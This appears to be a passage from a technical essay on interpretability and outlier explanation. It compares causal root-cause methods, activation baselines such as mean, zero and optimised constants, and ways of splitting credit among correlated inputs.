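Janzing and colleagues show how distance from the mean can mislead when one variable causes another. Let X follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let Y = X³. If X is 3, Y is 27, which is about 7 of Y's standard deviations from its mean. Y looks more extreme than X, but it is still the cube of X, as always. The tail probability is 0.135% for both, so both get an outlier score of 6.6, the negative natural log of that probability.

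An alternative is −log p(x), where the density p measures how common values near x are. Suppose the small unit outputs 4 on some new input. That is only 2.2 standard deviations above the mean, and 5% of D gives a higher output, but no input in D gives an output between 0.2 and 6.8. A density score would be very high at 4, while a score based on the upper tail would be the same as at 6.8. Unlike a tail probability, a density score depends on the units of measurement, since rescaling the variable shifts every score by a constant.

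### Tracing improbability to a mechanism

The causal method of Janzing and colleagues needs a model of how the variables affect one another. An arrow diagram without loops shows the direct effects, and an equation computes each variable from its direct causes (its "parents") and a noise term for everything else. The noise terms must be independent of one another. Each variable gets a conditional outlier score, which measures how surprising its value is given the values of its parents.

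In their example, Y = X + N, where X and the noise term N are independent and both have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Suppose X is 2 and N is 1. Then Y is 3, about 2.1 standard deviations above its mean, which makes it a slightly stronger outlier than X. But given that X is 2, the probability that Y is 3 or more is about 16%, so the unusual event happened at X rather than at Y.

They divide Y's score between X and N using Shapley values, with log-probabilities in place of expected outputs. Using the upper tail, they split Y's score of 4.08 into 3.01 for X and 1.07 for N.

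The same calculation changes the division for the small unit. In D, an output of 8.2 requires a = 4, b = 1.2 and c = 0, which have probabilities of 5%, 50% and 50%. The inputs are independent, so the order doesn't matter.

| Division on x* | a | b | c | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values of the deviation | 7.35 | 0.14 | 0.29 | 7.78 |
| Shapley values of the tail score | 3.00 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 4.38 |
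| Share of the deviation | 94% | 2% | 4% | |
| Share of the tail score | 68% | 16% | 16% | |

Both methods rank a first. The tail score gives b and c much more than the deviation does because, among inputs with a = 4, only a quarter produce an output as high as 8.2. It gives b and c equal shares, though c moved the output more, because each had an even chance of taking the value it did. The deviation is better for explaining why the output was so large, and the tail score is better for explaining why an output this large was so rare.

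Janzing and colleagues tested their method on real data from three English rivers that meet just above a measuring station. They fitted a linear equation for the flow at that station to 3,267 days of records, then examined the next 90 days. On 16 March 2019, the flow was 9.58 standard deviations above its mean. Its score given the upstream flows was only 2.39, so most of the anomaly came from upstream. On 13 March, all four stations had high conditional scores, which the researchers tentatively attribute to heavy rain. Rain affects all the rivers but isn't in their causal diagram, so the noise terms weren't independent. There was also no known root cause to check the results against.

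In their simulations, they knew the root causes because they had disturbed randomly chosen variables in 190 random diagrams. Conditional scores consistently found the disturbed variables better than distance from each variable's own mean did. In *Causal structure-based root cause analysis of outliers*, a later version of this work, Budhathoki, Minorics and colleagues write that existing techniques for explaining outliers "cannot tell what caused the outliers".

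### A version that uses integrated gradients

Shapley values take a lot of computation when there are many variables, and estimating a tail probability requires access to the original data. *Root Cause Explanation of Outliers under Noisy Mechanisms* (2023) replaces Shapley values with integrated gradients of the outlier score. *Score-based Integrated Gradient for Root Cause Explanations of Outliers* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2026) extends that approach with SIREN, a method that also handles curved relationships and noise whose size depends on a variable's parents.

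SIREN uses −log p as its outlier score. For each variable, it trains one neural network to predict the variable's value from its parents and another to estimate the gradient of the log density of its noise. To explain an outlier, SIREN moves the outlier's noise terms step by step towards normal values, with some randomness, and adds up the gradients along the way. It uses the chain rule to link noise terms far upstream to the final variable, and averages the results over many random paths.

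They claim that the contributions add up to the total change in the outlier score. Their proof omits a factor that appears in the definition and differs between variables, so the contributions as defined need not add up exactly.

They tested SIREN on 100 random diagrams with 50 to 100 variables each, an online shop with 11 interacting services, and a supply chain. They call the last two "real-world" in the abstract, but both used simulated delays. In each test, they altered the noise at some variables and checked how highly each method ranked those variables. The scores below run from 0 to 100, where 100 means the true root causes came first.

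| Method | Random diagrams | Online shop | Supply chain, top choice only |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIREN | 85.0 | 92.1 | 92.7 |
| Integrated gradients of the outlier score (BIGEN) | 75.7 | 89.4 | 56.8 |
| Distance from the value predicted by the parents (CIRCA) | 73.1 | 72.3 | 71.0 |
| Shapley values of the outlier score (CausalRCA) | 58.6 | 92.2 | 77.0 |
| Search for anomalous variables with normal parents | 51.4 | 50.4 | 62.8 |
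| Distance from each variable's own mean | 41.6 | 43.8 | 53.5 |

SIREN's advantage is clearest in the random diagrams, where its rivals usually found the root cause when there was only one but did much worse when there were more. In the online shop, where the relationships are linear, the older Shapley method did as well as SIREN. In the supply chain, SIREN's lead shrank as the ranking got longer, and over the top four choices it scored 82.0 against CIRCA's 80.5.

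The baseline that scores each variable by its distance from its own mean came last every time, but that isn't evidence against splitting a unit's deviation among its inputs. The baseline ignores how much each variable affected the outcome, whereas the split multiplies each input's distance from its mean by its weight. None of the six methods splits the final variable's deviation from its mean, so these benchmarks don't test the approach people use on hidden units.

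### What the causal method needs

Okati, Garrido Mejia and colleagues (2024), in *Root Cause Analysis of Outliers with Missing Structural Knowledge*, list three practical difficulties with the Shapley version. It needs the full causal diagram and its equations, it relies on Shapley values, which take a lot of computation, and it uses fitted equations in regions with little data. The last is hard to avoid because an outlier is far from most of the data used for fitting.

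The small unit shows how much the score can depend on the fitted density. On (0, 9, 0), b is 9, while D contains only 0.8 and 1.2. The observed share of values that large is zero, and its negative logarithm is infinite, so a finite score requires fitting a curve that extends beyond the data. The value 9 is unusual under both of the following curves, but its score is about 805 under a bell curve with b's mean of 1 and standard deviation of 0.2, and about 4.8 under a Cauchy distribution, which has much heavier tails, with the same centre and a scale of 0.2.

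Some newer work needs less knowledge of the diagram. Janzing and colleagues had proved that if X scores at least c, the chance that Y scores at least c + Δ is no more than e^(−Δ), or about 5% for Δ = 3, so a weak outlier is unlikely to cause a much stronger one. The published version of the 2024 work (Orchard, Okati and colleagues, 2025) extends this result to polytrees, diagrams with at most one route between any two variables. In *Root Cause Analysis of Outliers in Unknown Cyclic Graphs*, Schkoda and Janzing (2026) can shortlist root causes without the diagram, even if it has loops, as long as the equations are linear and the disturbance is strong enough.

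A neural network has the opposite problem, because its diagram and equations are known exactly but contain no noise. In the earlier version of the small unit, a = max(0, 4p + 4q − 4), where p is 1 on 10% of examples and q on 50%. When p and q are both 1, a is certain to be 4, so its conditional score is 0. The 3.00 that a had is split between p, which gets 2.30, and q, which gets 0.69. In a real network, all the improbability would pass back in this way to the input text or image, so no unit inside could be the root cause. Scoring the input would also require a probability model of texts or images.

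Stopping at the layer below avoids modelling the input, but the values of the units there aren't independent, because the units share causes further down. Another option is to use an approximate description and treat its errors as noise. For example, if the description is "it responds to a", then a = 4 has a surprise score of 3.00. Given a = 4, an output of 8.2 has a 25% chance, so the error scores 1.39, for a total of 4.38. Most of the surprise comes from a, and the rest comes from whatever the description leaves out.

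## Is the mean a fair reference when activations are skewed?

The splits above start from the small unit's mean output, 0.4225, and divide the remaining 7.78 among its inputs. The unit outputs 0 on 71.25% of D, 0.2 on 23.75% and between 6.8 and 8.2 on the other 5%, so its mean falls in the wide gap between 0.2 and 6.8. A distribution is skewed when most values lie near one end and the rest form a long tail. On a bell curve, the mean, the median (the middle value in sorted order) and the most common value are equal, so it doesn't matter which one we measure from. The small unit's median and most common value are both 0. Any unit that is off on most inputs has a similarly skewed distribution, and its rare firings are often the outliers that people want to explain.

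### Deviations in a unit that is usually off

Measuring from the mean leaves a deviation to explain even when the unit's output is typical. On (0, 0.8, 1) the unit outputs 0, as usual, but its deviation is −0.4225. Shapley values assign −0.357 of this to a, −0.029 to b and −0.037 to c. This suggests that a = 0 pushed the output down, even though a is 0 on 95% of D. Deviations from a mean always average to zero, so small negative deviations on the other inputs must balance the few large positive ones. If we measured from the median, 71% of the inputs would have no deviation.

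Counting standard deviations is also misleading. The strong firings lie 3.9 to 4.8 standard deviations above the mean. If activations were normally distributed, even the weakest of these firings would occur only about once in 22,000 inputs, but in D the unit fires this strongly on one input in 20. If a unit outputs some value m on a fraction p of inputs and 0 on the rest, its mean is pm and its standard deviation is m√(p(1 − p)), so each firing is √((1 − p)/p) standard deviations above the mean, whatever m is. That is 4.4 for a unit that fires on 5% of inputs and 31.6 for one that fires on 0.1%. The number of standard deviations reflects how rarely the unit fires and can't distinguish an unusual firing from a routine one.

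The mean also depends on how often the unit fires in D. The table shows how x* changes as we vary the share of inputs with a = 4 while the unit itself stays the same.

| Share of D with a = 4 | Mean output | Deviation on x* | In standard deviations | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.12 | 8.08 | 10.8 | 7.66 | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| 5% | 0.42 | 7.78 | 4.8 | 7.35 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 50% | 3.78 | 4.43 | 1.2 | 3.87 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
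| 100% | 7.50 | 0.70 | 1.3 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

The last three columns are Shapley values. In the bottom row, *a* has a value of zero, and the absence of *c* becomes the main explanation of the same 8.2.

One can fairly defend this behavior, because the answer to "Why was the output higher than usual?" depends on what is usual. If a is always 4, then a = 4 explains nothing unusual. This defense is good as long as people choose D for a reason and report it. It is weaker when D is whatever text or images were at hand, because how often a unit fires then depends partly on chance.

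### Other reference points

| Measure from | Value for the small unit | Deviation on x* | Question it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 8.2 | What produced the whole output? |
| Median | 0 | 8.2 | What sets this input apart from a typical one? |
| Mean over D | 0.42 | 7.78 | What moved the output from its average? |
| Mean when the unit is on | 1.47 or 7.5 | 6.73 or 0.7 | Why is this firing stronger than other firings? |
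| A value resampled from D | usually 0 | from 0 to 8.2, averaging 7.78 | How does this input compare with a random one? |
| An optimised constant | depends on later layers | varies | How much does the network need this unit's information? |
| A matched input, here (0, 1.2, 0) | 0.2 | 8.0 | What difference did a make? |

Zero and the median agree here, but they may differ for a unit with no natural "off" state. The mean when the unit is on depends on how we define "on". It is 7.5 if only the strong firings count, but 1.47 if any positive output counts, because the weak firings at 0.2 pull it down.

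For a unit like this one, it may be clearer to explain an outlier in two steps. The average output is 0.05 when a = 0 and 7.5 when a = 4, so a accounts for 7.45 of the activation on x*. The remaining 0.7 above the average of 7.5 comes from b (0.2) and c (0.5). Explaining the activation in one step from the mean of 0.4225 mixes the reason the unit fired at all with the reason it fired harder than usual. The two-step explanation requires a clear gap between the unit's on and off activations, which many real units don't have.

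### Substituting a value for an activation

A baseline can be subtracted from an activation or fed into the network. Subtracting a baseline of 0.4225 from 8.2 doesn't change what the network computes, even if the unit never outputs 0.4225. But DeepLIFT and integrated gradients, with the mean input as the baseline, feed the unit a = 0.2, b = 1 and c = 0.5, none of which occurs in D. Ablation also feeds in a baseline, replacing an activation with a chosen value and running the rest of the network on the result.

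An appendix to Redwood Research's *Causal scrubbing* gives three objections to ablating with zero or the mean.

One objection is that both the mean and zero can put the network in a state that real inputs never produce. If a module's activations formed a ring, for instance, their mean would lie in the empty centre. The objection applies to the small unit's mean but not to zero, its most common output.

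The measured effect can also be arbitrary. Suppose a model predicts a number, and its predictions happen to rise when an irrelevant module is stuck at its mean. Training never corrected the model's behavior in that state. Mean ablation then makes the module look useful on data where the predictions are already too high, and improves the model on data where they are too low.

The researchers also object that replacing an activation with a constant removes variation the network may use. In an example they admit is "somewhat unrealistic", a model is trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. The model normally relies on modules M1 and M2, but when M2 is off it uses M3 instead and does nearly as well. Setting M2 to zero triggers this fallback, so M2 appears to do nothing. If M2's output comes from a different input, the model still uses it and performs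 much worse. This is why causal scrubbing uses resampling, which takes replacements from other inputs in D.

### The case for the mean

The strongest argument for the mean is that it is the best guess of an activation, without seeing the input, under squared error. Li and Janson (2024) note in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* that the mean is also the best replacement for an activation if the network's output is linear in that activation and the change in output is measured by squared distance. By this measure, the mean is therefore the best reference for a weighted sum such as z. But most networks are highly nonlinear, and Li and Janson warn that the mean can then be an arbitrarily poor replacement.

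The result also depends on the penalty. Here is how three replacements for the small unit's output compare over D.

| Replacement | Average squared error | Average absolute error | Inputs left unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero (also the median) | 2.84 | 0.42 | 71% |
| Mean | 2.66 | 0.71 | 0% |
| Random value from D | 5.32 | 0.78 | 56% |

The mean has the lowest squared error by a small margin, because squaring gives the rare large activations a lot of weight. Zero has the lowest absolute error and leaves most inputs unchanged. Resampling has the highest error on both measures because it sometimes inserts a strong activation where there was none.

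There is also practical evidence for using the mean rather than zero as the reference. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) describes cutting a language model down to the parts needed for one task. When the removed parts were set to zero instead of their mean, the model had to keep more parts to perform well. The paper's explanation is that every part of a transformer (the usual design for language models) writes to a shared internal state, so setting even an irrelevant part to zero can disrupt later parts that matter. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), however, describes the mean as only a partial solution to the problem of unusual activations.

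Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, compared several replacement values for ablated neurons. They included each neuron's most common value because they thought it might be a default from which the neuron departs when it detects something. They ablated random neurons in the attention layers of four models, in steps of 10%, and recorded how often each model's top prediction was still right. The table shows percentage accuracy with half the neurons ablated.

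| Replacement | Mistral 7B (text) | RoBERTa Large (text) | ViT Base (images) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (intact model) | 60.1 | 73.0 | 80.3 |
| Most common value | 51.3 | 52.6 | 47.7 |
| Mean | 49.7 | 51.1 | 48.7 |
| Zero | 48.0 | 48.7 | 48.7 |
| Resampled | 17.9 to 27.0 | 16.1 to 24.8 | 39.3 |

The most common value did best on the text models, but only slightly better than the mean. On images, zero, the mean and the most common value were statistically indistinguishable. In RoBERTa, the most common value did worse than both zero and the mean when 90% of the neurons were ablated.

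Pochinkov and colleagues took replacement activations from random characters, random tokens, model-written text or random pixels. Redwood's proposal is to draw them from ordinary inputs in the same dataset, so the poor results for resampling are not a fair test of it. A large drop in performance also isn't a fault if the aim is to find out whether a part matters.

The study provides little evidence about skewed units, because most of the neurons had roughly symmetric activations centred on zero, where the mean, the median and the most common value are nearly equal. Pochinkov and colleagues chose attention neurons partly because they have no activation function that favours positive values, which made the analysis easier. The small unit does have such a function.

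### Choosing the constant by optimisation

Li and Janson define the importance of a component (a neuron, an attention head or a whole layer) by how well the model could have done without that component's information. They distinguish two ways ablation can hurt performance. Deletion removes information about the input. Spoofing inserts misleading information, which makes the model process the input as if it were a different one or gives its later layers contradictory signals.

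In one illustration, a classifier sees only two possible inputs, which have different correct labels, and it uses a single component to tell them apart. Without that component's information, the best prediction is 50% for each label, which gives a loss of 0.69. If the component's value is instead replaced with its value on the other input, the classifier is certain of the wrong label and the loss is infinite, though losing the component's information accounts for only 0.69 of it.

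To keep spoofing to a minimum, they replace the component's value with the constant that does the least damage:

a* = the value of a that minimises E[ L(M(X, a), M(X)) ]

X is an input drawn from the task, M(X) is the intact model's output, M(X, a) is its output with the component fixed at a, and L measures how far apart the two outputs are. The constant a* minimizes the expected loss and is found by gradient descent starting from the mean. No replacement chosen independently of the input can have a lower expected loss. A resampled value, for example, is a random choice among constants, so its expected loss is an average of theirs and can't be lower than the best constant's.

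They tested this on GPT-2-small, a 2019 language model, using prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to". They ablated each attention head and each of the other main blocks in turn, then compared the resulting ranking with one based on matched prompts that had random names in place of the originals.

| Replacement | Loss from the optimised constant as a share of this method's loss (median component) | Rank correlation with matched prompts |
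|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resampled | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Optimised constant | 100% | 0.907 |

For the typical component, about two-thirds of the damage from mean ablation came from the replacement value, not the missing information. The effect was also large when most of the model was ablated at once. With only 1,000 connections kept, the best subnetwork with optimised constants had 62% less loss than the best with mean ablation and 88% less than the best with resampling.

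A low loss isn't conclusive, because an optimised constant could activate a mechanism that the model never normally uses for the task. Li and Janson think this is unlikely for complex tasks, since spare mechanisms would waste capacity. They also admit that some components may have no neutral value, if everything they output conveys something definite about the input.

An optimised constant is a poor baseline for explaining why a unit fired, because it depends on what later layers do with the unit's output. Suppose h feeds only into a later unit that computes max(0, h − 1). The constant that best preserves this unit's output, by squared error, is 1.325. If the later unit copies h instead, the best constant is 0.4225, even though a, b and c are unchanged.

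One of their extensions does suit skewed units. It allows several constants and uses whichever works best for each input, to test whether a component in effect sorts inputs into classes. Using 0.05 and 7.5 for the small unit would leave less than 1% of its variance unexplained, compared with all of it when using the mean.

### Inputs that matter because they are absent

The small unit's weight for c is −1, so the presence of c lowers its output. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) say in *What is Missing?* that a neuron encodes the absence of a concept if the concept's presence would lower its activation. Such a neuron needs a negative connection to whatever detects the concept, and something else to turn it on. In the small unit, a turns it on.

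They built a small network by hand that works like a motion detector in the fruit fly. One output fires for left-to-right motion and subtracts any right-to-left motion. They explained that output on a clip with only left-to-right motion, using integrated gradients from a zero baseline. The explanation highlighted the motion in the clip but did not show that the output also depends on the absence of right-to-left motion.

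To see how common such neurons are, they found the 100 images that most activated each channel or neuron in the final layer of three image classifiers. They then pasted a small patch into a random corner of each image and measured the activation again. The patch was either random or one that the neuron responded to least.

| Classifier | Average activation with no patch | With a random patch | With a least activating patch |
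|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 0.94 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.24 |

Compared with random patches, the least activating ones made a statistically significant difference to all 512 channels in VGG19, 2,036 of 2,048 in ResNet-50 and 615 of 768 neurons in ViT-B/16. The absent concepts often came from a closely related class. For example, one ResNet-50 channel that helps to recognise border collies responds less to features of Leonbergers, another dog breed. The effect on the classifier's prediction is less certain. Pasting in eight least activating patches changed 84% of correct predictions, compared with 8% for random patches, but the least activating patches may themselves have looked like another class. When no neuron's activation was allowed to rise, the figures were 8.2% and 3.5%.

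This counts against zero as a baseline, which gives c no credit on x*. The mean only partly solves the problem, because it gives a feature's absence credit in proportion to how common the feature is. In the split of z, c contributes 0.5 because it is present on half of D. If it were present on 1% of D, it would contribute 0.01, although inserting it would still lower the output by 1. A breed-specific detail is rare in a dataset of 1,000 classes, so a mean baseline would give its absence almost no credit.

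It also matters whether we split the credit among units in the layer below or among pixels. If the layer below has a unit for spaniel snouts, that unit can receive credit for being off. Pixel attribution can only credit pixels that are in the image, so it can't point to a missing snout, whatever the baseline. Hesse and colleagues get around this by running the attribution on other images, including some that contain the concept, and looking for negative contributions. They also search for the inputs that lower a neuron's activation most.

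They showed why this matters with a skin-lesion classifier trained on images in which every benign example had a colourful patch. Without correction, the classifier learned to rely on the patch. The usual remedy penalises the model during training if the patch contributes to the "benign" output. With this penalty, the model still treated the lack of a patch as a sign of malignancy, and its accuracy was 41% on test images where only the malignant examples had patches. Penalising the patch's contribution to both outputs raised this to 59%. On unbiased images, the model with both penalties averaged 81%, the same as a model trained on unbiased data.

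### Units that hardly vary

The massive activations described earlier pose the opposite problem. They are large on almost every text but stay close to their means, so an explanation based on deviations from the mean barely covers them. Sun and colleagues found them about as essential in the larger LLaMA2-13B, where the biggest averages −1,277.5 with a standard deviation of only 14.6. Setting them to zero cut that model's average accuracy from 71.94% to 37.50%, while setting them to their means left it at 71.92%.

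Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, repeated the test on many more models. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. These are their results on Wikipedia text for five of the models.

| Model | Original | Set to mean | Set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 7.26 | 7.26 | 18,441 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 4.99 | 26 million |
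| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 10.89 | 109.65 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 6.38 | 7.09 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.08 | 6.23 |

Replacing the values with their means was almost harmless in every model, but replacing them with zero was disastrous in only some. Owen and colleagues haven't found a clear sign that distinguishes the two groups. Deviations from the mean therefore leave out something vital in Mistral-7B and something nearly irrelevant in Phi-4, and one can't tell from the deviations whether the missing part matters.

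Newer work supports the idea that these constants serve a function. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 200 studies of tokens that attract much of a model's attention while carrying little information. In attention, each token gathers information from others in proportions that must add up to 1. On one widely discussed explanation, a token with nothing relevant to gather must still direct its attention somewhere, so the model learns to send it to a harmless place such as the first token. The survey also lists an account close to that of Sun and colleagues, in which the large values act as a fixed bias within attention. A method that reports only what is different about a text would report little at the tokens that receive the most attention.

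Whether a unit's activations are skewed can depend on what we count as an entry of D. Sun and colleagues averaged the values at fixed positions, and Owen and colleagues used separate means for the first token and for later ones. Suppose we averaged over all tokens instead. In LLaMA2-13B the massive activations occur only on the first token, and the test texts were 4,096 tokens long. If the value on the other tokens is close to 0, the mean is about −0.3 and the first token of every text lies 64 standard deviations from it. A unit that was almost constant at a fixed position is now extremely skewed, and a search for outliers would flag the start of every document.

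Both counts are legitimate, but neither shows whether the model depends on the value. To find out, researchers need to report the mean as well as the deviation, and test what happens when they remove the mean.

### What would favour one baseline over another

"Why did the unit fire at all?" and "why did it fire more than usual?" are different questions, and we can't determine by experiment which one to ask. Once we have chosen a question, evidence can help us judge whether the mean is a fair reference for it.

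If the baseline is meant to represent missing information, Li and Janson's test is reasonable, and the constant with the lowest loss is the one to use. They tested whole attention heads and blocks, and Pochinkov and colleagues studied mostly symmetric neurons, so the obvious next step is to run the same comparison on units that are usually off. That comparison should score outliers separately, because a replacement of zero is exactly right on 71% of the small unit's inputs and so does well on average absolute error, even though it is off by 8.2 on x*.

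Researchers can test whether a baseline reveals causes by planting a cause and checking whether the explanation identifies it, as Hesse and colleagues did with the hand-built motion detector. A baseline that misses a known negative connection in a two-layer network shouldn't be trusted to find one in a larger network. Planted causes are simpler than those that training produces, so passing such a test is weaker evidence than failing it.

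We can't settle whether the mean is a fair reference by changing the inputs that an explanation ranks highest and checking whether the activation falls as predicted, because the result depends on the replacement values. On x*, setting c to zero does nothing, which matches the zero baseline. Drawing c at random from D lowers the output by 0.5 on average, which matches the mean baseline. Setting c to 1 lowers it by 1, which matches the matched-input baseline. Each baseline passes the test that uses its own replacement value. A fairer test would change the original text or image in a realistic way, without using any of the baselines, and check which explanation best predicted the new activation.

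## How to divide a deviation among correlated inputs

The small unit's inputs are independent, so knowing that a is 4 doesn't help us predict b or c. The inputs to real units are rarely independent, because the units in a layer compute their values from the same text or image and many of them track overlapping properties of it. These correlations make a deviation harder to divide among the inputs, even for a plain weighted sum with no ReLU.

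Suppose two inputs, u and v, each follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9. When u is 2, v averages 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.9²), or about 0.44.

### Large contributions that cancel

Suppose a unit computes z = 10u − 9v, where u and v each have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9. If both inputs are 3, multiplying each weight by the input's distance from its mean gives u a contribution of 30 and v a contribution of −27, so z deviates from its mean by 3. The variance of z is 10² + 9² − 2 × 10 × 9 × 0.9 = 19, so its standard deviation is 4.36. The output is therefore only 0.7 standard deviations above its mean, although each contribution is larger than six standard deviations. Looking only at the largest contribution would make this ordinary output seem to have an unusually strong cause.

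The two numbers are correct. If we lowered u from 3 to 0 and left v at 3, z would fall by 30. But when v is 3, u averages 2.7, and 0 is about six standard deviations below that. So the contributions describe what would happen in situations that almost never arise in D.

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, 2026) describes a case of this kind in a trained model. Turner, Wu and Batson trained a one-layer language model and a transcoder, a second network that reproduces the output of the model's neurons using features that are easier to interpret. They could then read from the weights how strongly each token, and each position in the text, pushes a given feature up or down.

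One feature fires strongly only on newline tokens, and its 50 highest activations all occur in repeated declarations in computer code. Its largest positive weights come from positions in the text, while its weight from the newline token is positive but weak. These weights misleadingly suggest that the feature tracks how far into the text a token is.

Position affects the feature directly and through attention. Turner and colleagues compared these two paths at every position of 271 texts and found that when one path's input was higher by 1, the other's was lower by 0.993 on average (r² = 0.912). Their sum is therefore roughly constant, though these figures imply that it still varies about a third as widely as either path alone. At its largest, the sum is about 30% of what the feature needs to fire.

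Starting from the mean would remove the constant part of the total, but it wouldn't fix this. Wherever the direct input was far above its mean, the split would still give one path a large positive contribution and the other a nearly equal negative one.

The feature fires because attention brings input from tokens typical of code, such as "public" and ");". Newlines and other whitespace tokens receive similar amounts of this input, but most of the other whitespace tokens stay below the threshold because their direct weights to the feature are strongly negative.

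### Credit for an input the unit doesn't read

Now suppose that z = u, so the unit has no connection to v, and that u and v are both 2. The deviation is 2, and it seems obvious that all of it belongs to u. Whether Shapley values assign it all to u depends on how we treat inputs we haven't fixed yet.

With independent (or marginal) sampling, we draw the missing input from its overall distribution, ignoring its correlation with the fixed input. With conditional sampling, we draw it only from values that occur alongside the fixed input. Both methods start from an expected output of 0 and end at 2, and both give u all the credit if we fix u first. If we fix v first, the expected value of u remains 0 under independent sampling, so v gets nothing. Under conditional sampling, fixing v at 2 raises the expected value of u to 1.8, so v gets 1.8 and u gets the remaining 0.2.

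| Sampling | Order | Credit to u | Credit to v |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | u, then v | 2 | 0 |
| Independent | v, then u | 2 | 0 |
| **Independent, average** | | **2** | **0** |
| Conditional | u, then v | 2 | 0 |
| Conditional | v, then u | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| **Conditional, average** | | **1.1** | **0.9** |

The same thing would happen to the small unit if we included the quantity d, which is 1 whenever a is 4 but has no connection to the unit. Conditional sampling would divide a's 7.6 contribution to z equally between a and d, giving each 3.8.

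### True to the model or true to the data

Lundberg and Lee defined each input's contribution using conditional expectations, but approximated these with independent sampling because they are hard to compute. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, treated the approximation as an error to correct. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argued instead that the approximation was right and the definition was wrong.

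Aas and colleagues argue that the value of a set of inputs should be the best prediction of the output from those inputs alone. Under squared error, this is the conditional expectation. They tested several ways of estimating it on simulated data. With ten inputs and a model whose output changes in steps, independent sampling had an average error of 1.18 per contribution, and their best method had an error of 0.20. They also explained the predictions of a model that estimates the risk of mortgage default from 28 measures of customers' bank accounts. For one customer, the group of measures that raised the predicted risk most under their method lowered it most under independent sampling.

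These errors are distances from the exact conditional values, so they show that independent sampling approximates conditional sampling badly, but not which of the two we should want. The tests by Janzing and colleagues have the opposite bias, because they used linear models and took each weight times the input's distance from its mean as the correct answer, which is exactly what independent sampling estimates.

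Their main argument, which doesn't depend on the tests, is that an explanation of a program's output should describe how its inputs affect it, and so should use the effect of setting an input rather than observing it. If we observe that v is 2, we should expect u to be high as well, but setting v to 2 in the program changes neither u nor the output z = u. They keep the real properties of an object separate from the numbers someone feeds into the program, and make no claim about how the real properties influence one another. This makes independent sampling easier to justify, but the resulting contributions explain only the program.

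The main weakness of independent sampling is that it runs the model on inputs that don't occur. This is harmless for a weighted sum, but not for a unit that outputs max(0, u − v − 1). This unit fires on about 1.3% of D, because u and v rarely differ by more than 1. On (2, 2) it outputs 0, which is 0.002 below its mean. Independent sampling pairs u = 2 with ordinary values of v, such as 0 or −1, and the unit fires strongly on these pairs. So u gets a contribution of 0.54 and v gets −0.54, although the unit's output is typical. Conditional sampling gives contributions of about 0.002 and −0.004.

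Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, point out that someone could exploit this problem with independent sampling, a method two of them had earlier defended. A model that relies entirely on a person's racial background for real inputs can be altered to behave differently on unrealistic ones, and independent sampling may then give racial background no credit. They still object to conditional sampling because it can give similar credit to two correlated inputs when the model uses only one.

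ManifoldShap is a compromise that sets inputs as independent sampling does but averages only over results that fall within a realistic region. It needs a second model to judge what is realistic, and it still gives some credit to unused inputs. For z = u on (2, 2), if we count the 99% of D nearest the mean as realistic, v gets about 0.68, compared with 0.9 from conditional sampling.

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that the choice between independent and conditional sampling depends on the purpose. Independent sampling is "true to the model" because it credits only inputs the model uses, while conditional sampling is "true to the data" because it reflects the relationships among the inputs.

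The example for independent sampling is a bank's model that predicts loan defaults. The researchers ranked each applicant's features by contribution, set them to their means one at a time, and measured how far the predicted risk fell. Independent sampling did much better, but the test favoured it because the model was linear before its final conversion to a probability. For such a model, independent sampling ranks each feature by how much the score changes when the feature is set to its mean.

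To test conditional sampling, they took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a sparse linear model, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the rest. Conditional sampling found more of the 40 genes than independent sampling did, because it spread credit to the genes the model had ignored. This test depends less on the methods being compared, since the researchers knew the true causes. But independent sampling did about as well when they fitted a model that spreads weight among correlated genes. Fitting that model took seconds, while the conditional calculation took six hours on a laptop.

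Chen and colleagues also see some use in crediting an input that the model never receives. They trained a model to predict whether people would die within five years, without giving it body mass index. Conditional sampling still gave body mass index credit because it correlates with inputs such as waist circumference. Such credit could reveal that a model relies on a sensitive characteristic through a correlated input, though they note simpler ways to check.

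*Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) similarly recommends independent sampling for explaining the model and conditional sampling for exploring the data. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calls the question "a source of controversy".

For a hidden unit, independent sampling seems the better default, because we know the unit's connections and an input with no connection to it can't have made it fire. Conditional sampling makes more sense when the "inputs" are concepts from a description, such as "snowmobile" for channel 136, because only correlations link a concept to the unit. Independent sampling still produces unrealistic inputs for hidden units, which is especially a problem when the deviation is divided through many layers with many ReLUs.

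### An unusual input with an ordinary output

Let z = u + v, and suppose u is 2 and v is −2. The deviation of z is 0, so a method that divides deviations has nothing to explain. But the input is very unusual, because v is normally close to 1.8 when u is 2, and −2 is almost nine standard deviations below that.

Neither value is unusual alone, as each is only two standard deviations from its mean. The Mahalanobis distance detects this kind of oddity by taking correlations into account:

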